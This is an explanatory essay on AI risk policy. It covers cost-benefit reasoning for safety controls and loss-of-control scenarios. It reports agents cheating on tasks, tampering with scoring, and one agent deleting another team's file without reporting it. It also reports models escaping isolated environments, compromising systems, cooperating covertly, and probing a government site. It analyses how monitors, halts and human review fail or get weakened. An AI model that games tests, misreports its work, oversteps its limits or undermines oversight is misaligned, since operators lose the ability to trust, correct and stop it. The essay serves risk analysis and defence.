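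In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these estimates are about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade. With Jones's other main estimates, the AI experts' figure would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, and the forecasters' figure would justify no spending.

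Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

Their objection is about public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies make decisions, but think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine. They add, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risks, so a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

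Supporters of forecasting reply that every budget implies a probability. Reason magazine reported one such calculation by the legal scholar Richard Posner. He put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent one, which implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher.

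His calculation sets the budget equal to the expected loss. But a sensible government might spend less than that if the research could remove only part of the risk, so 1 in 500,000 is better read as a minimum. The reply also doesn't answer the main objection. Doing nothing is a bet that the risk is small, but that doesn't make anyone's estimate of the risk accurate.

We can calculate how likely a harm would have to be for a control to pay for itself. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, a filter that stops 90% of attacks and costs $7.7 million a year is worthwhile when the yearly probability of an attack is above about 1 in 120,000. A ban that stops half of attacks but costs $50 billion a year in lost good uses needs a probability above 10%. People who disagree about whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1% can therefore still agree to add the filter and reject the ban.

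This approach is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help under many assumptions. It also makes the dispute matter less for some other harms. Hospitals can count break-ins and schools can count victims of fake nude images, so neither needs an estimate of extinction risk to choose its controls.

### Why competitors spend too little on safety

The cost rule includes losses to everyone, but a company has a financial reason to count only its own. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later paper on the Gordon–Loeb model, therefore adds a company's private losses to the losses a breach imposes on others to find the best level of spending for society.

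Suppose a software supplier expects to lose $2 million from attacks and its customers expect to lose $18 million. If each $1 million spent on security halves the remaining risk, the supplier gains most by spending about $0.5 million, which leaves total expected losses of $14.4 million. The supplier and its customers together would gain most if it spent about $3.8 million, which would leave expected losses of $1.4 million.

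Competition can widen the gap between what a control is worth to society and what it is worth to the developer. Suppose an AI control costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $5 million of the developer's expected losses and $45 million of other people's. Society gains $30 million, but the developer loses $15 million. If rivals do not add the control, some customers will switch to them to avoid refusals, and the developer might lose another $30 million in profit. Attackers can switch too, so the control prevents less harm than if every developer had it.

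An agreement among all developers would stop customers from leaving, but each developer would still lose $15 million by adding the control. Making developers pay for the harm they cause, or requiring the control by law, would address that loss.

Competition does not always have this effect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually trace the accident to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace. Pressure from TikTok led its competitors to rely more on algorithmic recommendations, arguably with too little attention to safety. By this reasoning, an AI company has more to lose from abusive images that its chatbot posts in public than from a phishing message that nobody can connect to its model.

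Narayanan and Kapoor think countries are less likely to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They exclude deliberate misuse from this argument. A government that lets a company publish a dangerous model may gain from a stronger AI industry while criminals use the model against people abroad.

Jones thinks AI companies' decisions affect others so much that government intervention could almost certainly improve the outcome. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The tax could fund research that benefits every company's users but no company would fund alone. But a careful developer would pay the same tax on each chip as a careless one, so the tax would give neither a reason to add better safeguards to its own models.

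## Does the same reasoning hold when the AI itself is the danger?

When a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, or a teenager uses one to make a fake nude, the system does what its user wants. An AI system could also do harm that nobody wanted. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

Controls can still be placed at the source of the danger or further out. At the source, a developer can train the AI system to have safe aims. Operators can then limit what the system is allowed to do, monitor it, and keep the ability to halt it. If these controls fail, courts, regulators and emergency services may still be able to respond. But unlike a leaking chemical tank, a capable AI system might be able to interfere with the controls around it.

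### Degrees of lost control

Some researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include brief departures from what a system should do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and found none that a government could readily act on. Definitions from other industries were little help. In aviation, for example, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone.

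They then assessed 40 scenarios from the research literature by their severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. This led them to three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

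Stix and colleagues count bounded and strict loss as loss of control, but not deviation. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at roughly the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Most of the concrete scenarios they found were bounded. Backups and emergency plans could limit the damage in those cases, but after a strict loss of control there might be nobody left to use them.

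People can also lose control of AI gradually, without being able to say when it happened. Stix and colleagues therefore think some deviations are worth studying as early warnings, even though they do little damage.

### Training for safe aims

The outer controls would matter much less if developers could be sure that a system had safe aims, but tests of leading models do not give them that assurance.

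The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

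The table gives the average rate over 25 scenarios for five models. The last column applies each rate to 10,000 tasks, which a large company's agents might complete in a day.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Equivalent in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 800 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 1,860 |
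| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 6,280 |

Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute came to a similar view after its own tests. The institute thinks that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, including its safety training, and not only on how capable the model is. This is a good reason to keep working on the source control.

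The institute's results are also a reason not to rely on it alone. Every model the institute checked for cheating on computer security tests tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each. Those differences could easily be due to chance, so they aren't evidence that the problem was shrinking from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra came later and did far better in Gray Swan's tests, but the two sets of tests are too different to compare directly.

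Asking a model whether it has cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

Taking a shortcut in a test is very different from resisting shutdown, and nobody knows how well one predicts the other. The tests may also overrate some models. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice, and they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that behaved well only when tested would get an excellent score. Adding a second training method might not help, since most of the alignment techniques Dung and Mai examined share this weakness.

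### Limits on where a system works and what it can do

Stix and colleagues would like to set limits based on a model's abilities and tendencies, but researchers do not agree on which abilities make loss of control possible or how strong they must be. The *Playbook* therefore focuses on three things outside the model that an operator can change today.

The deployment context is the setting and the task together. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets, although both work for the military. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions are what its operator authorises it to do with them. If a hospital connects an agent to its email system, that connection is an affordance. The hospital might give the agent permission to draft messages but not to send them.

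Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions that its task requires. Before adding one, the operator should consider everything else the system could do with it. They also warn that a future system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting more access, so these limits depend partly on the people who can change them.

They treat critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, where a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Rejecting a use counts as elimination in the workplace ranking of controls, and it works even if nobody knows the system's aims. The most dependable early control may therefore be a customer's decision not to use a system for a particular job, rather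 than anything the developer does in training.

Such decisions are hard to maintain when competitors choose the opposite. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI into more sensitive work and give it wider access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be unsafe aims or an ordinary malfunction, so even solving alignment completely would not remove the danger. They consider it highly unlikely that such a society would avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely.

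That conclusion depends on whether the yearly risk falls. If the risk were 1% every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one event in a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of an event would never exceed about 2%, however long the period. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the real risk. Their proposals for living with the vulnerability, which include testing, monitoring, deployment rules and emergency plans, are meant to keep the risk low for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

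### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

During security tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped the environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that several agents had been working together before the attack. OpenAI stopped some of its work and improved its security, but the improvements proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

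On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

| Control | What happened in September |
|---|---|
| Training the model to respect its limits | The model went beyond them |
| Isolated computing environment | A configuration error left a gap |
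| Monitoring | It detected the internet access |
| Ability to halt the model | It failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) |
| Decision by the company | OpenAI stopped its most advanced training and evaluation for 11 days |

Without the monitoring, OpenAI might not have known that its other controls had failed. The incident was a deviation on the *Playbook*'s scale, because nobody has reported serious damage from it. But a halt mechanism that fails when someone needs it would be just as useless in a worse incident.

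In November, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most capable research models now train without live internet access, and teams of its own models test the barriers by trying to get out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors track everything these models do, and any internet access alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. Output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so a fault there should not leave a model running unsupervised.

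Each model must pass a safety review before employees use it and another before its public release. OpenAI did not claim that nobody could breach its isolated environments.

During the pause, OpenAI had also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should prepare structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training. This would partly address Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. OpenAI considers a full safety case, with the rigor of those for aircraft or nuclear plants, a distant goal.

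The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay between a problem starting and the agent stopping. Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds. If monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a problem, staff take 10 minutes to decide, and stopping takes 35 seconds, the agent completes 487 actions after the problem begins. If an alert arrives within one minute and triggers the halt automatically, it completes 19. An instant halt would prevent only seven actions in either case. OpenAI's automatic pause could therefore matter more than the speed of Control Room, provided that the monitors detect the problem.

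### A safety study of coding agents

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found delays of this kind in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an imaginary but typical AI company that lets an agent write code for its own systems. They define loss of control as the company no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

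No catastrophic loss of control has occurred, so the team had no rate to work from and could not estimate the risk by multiplying probabilities. They instead used three methods that safety engineers developed for complicated systems. They based their description of the company on public documents and assumed it already had access limits, isolated environments, monitoring and human review of the agent's code.

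Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in a plan before anyone examines the finished system. The team combined AI companies' published safety frameworks with laws and other public documents to form the plan, and found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The plan described access limits and monitoring in some detail, but assigned nobody to keep the access rules up to date, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents, or pause and restrict a model. It gave someone the authority to expand a model's use but nobody the authority to reduce it. Companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

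In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts map who controls what and what information each controller receives, then consider what happens if an order is missing, wrong or late. In one scenario, the safety team orders a halt after the agent has done damage. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the company's rules may have required too many approvals. The halt could come too late even if every person and program did its job correctly.

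The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how everyday work can wear down a sound design. Carlucci and colleagues identified four ways this could happen:

- Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours.
- The company switches to a more capable model while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's code accumulates until people and tests judge new code against it, so its mistakes begin to look normal.
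- Reviewers read the agent's explanation next to its code, and check that the two match instead of judging the code independently.

Suppose reviewers have 400 hours a week to review 800 changes, or 30 minutes per change. If agents triple the number of changes, the reviewers have 10 minutes for each. Nobody has decided to weaken the control, and the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change.

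The same pressure for speed may also loosen permissions and monitoring. In the beta-factor model, a larger share of each control's failures would then have a common cause. The company would not notice this if it checked only that every control still existed. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number of exceptions to the rules. They suggest publishing summaries and giving an auditor the full data in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

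Nobody has confirmed that these problems occur in a real company. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the four patterns can occur without hostile intent. An agent trying to avoid oversight would be a different and probably harder problem.

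### One system, several layers

*Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at AISI, addresses the harder problem of an AI that is itself the danger. It takes its title from a book by Nancy Leveson and argues, as she does, against looking for a single root cause.

The essay explains that anyone who oversees a system needs information about it, enough understanding to interpret the information, a sound way of deciding, and the power to act. A company needs accurate records of what its agents have done. A regulator needs staff who can analyse those records and leaders free of improper influence. The public needs enough political and economic power to make companies and governments respond.

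An AI system with general abilities could in principle affect oversight at each of these levels. It might interfere with a company's records, influence a regulator through lobbying, or mislead the public. Because one success could make the next easier, the essay describes loss of control as a process that can be self-reinforcing, even if people later identify a moment when it became irreversible.

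This differs from most misuse, where someone who tricks a chatbot has usually gained no influence over a DNA supplier's screening. An agent may already write the developer's software, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. People may then struggle to check the oversight. In Yang's experiment, two AI judges from the same company tended to miss the same dangerous actions, even though nothing was trying to make them fail together.

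If three independent controls each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if an AI system that gets past the first control can weaken the other two, so that each then fails half the time, all three fail together 2.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 25 times as often. Testing each control separately would not reveal this. The developer would have to test them together and keep at least one where the system can't access or influence it.

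People provide some of that independence, because an employee can refuse an order or report a danger. The essay points out that automating AI research would leave fewer people who could do either. Whistleblower protection laws would then provide less protection, even if their wording stayed the same.

AI could also strengthen oversight. The essay suggests tools that trace which system took an action, help slow-moving institutions anticipate problems, and protect people from manipulation. But a tool built on the same model as the system it monitors might share that system's faults, so a developer would need to show that the two fail in different ways.

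### Could society be the last layer?

Many of society's defences would work against an AI system as well as against a criminal. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, found agents apparently from OpenAI trying, without success, to hack a US Department of Education website. This is a single case, which OpenAI had not confirmed. If Transluce is right, the website's defences held after OpenAI's own controls had failed to restrain the agents, and an outside organisation noticed the attempt.

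OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control, and to help defenders repair weaknesses before dangerous abilities become widely available. Hospitals and software companies need to do some of the same work to defend against criminals. People might also be able to end a bounded loss of control by shutting down or replacing the servers involved, so Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to carry out.

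The first argument against relying on society is that it acts slowly. Leveson notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change. Courts are slow too. In November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state asked for a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, the order may prevent later incidents, but it will have come too late to stop those 80.

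Governments may also choose not to act. In September, US President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. According to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The strongest objection is that a system able to overcome a well-funded developer's controls might also be able to influence the officials who would have to respond, or act faster than they could. No real event has tested this. If it is true, a plan to shut down the servers would be least reliable against the most capable systems, where people would need it most.

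Society is therefore a reasonable last layer against deviations and many bounded losses, but a poor one against a strict loss of control. Its most useful controls against such a loss would have to come much earlier, in decisions about where advanced systems may work and whether developers may continue training them. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop.

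In September, OpenAI decided both when to pause and when it was safe to resume. A regulator with the power to extend the pause would have made a second judgement without the company's interest in returning to work. But it would have needed its own experts and direct access to the evidence, because otherwise a mistake in the company's account of the incident could have misled them both.
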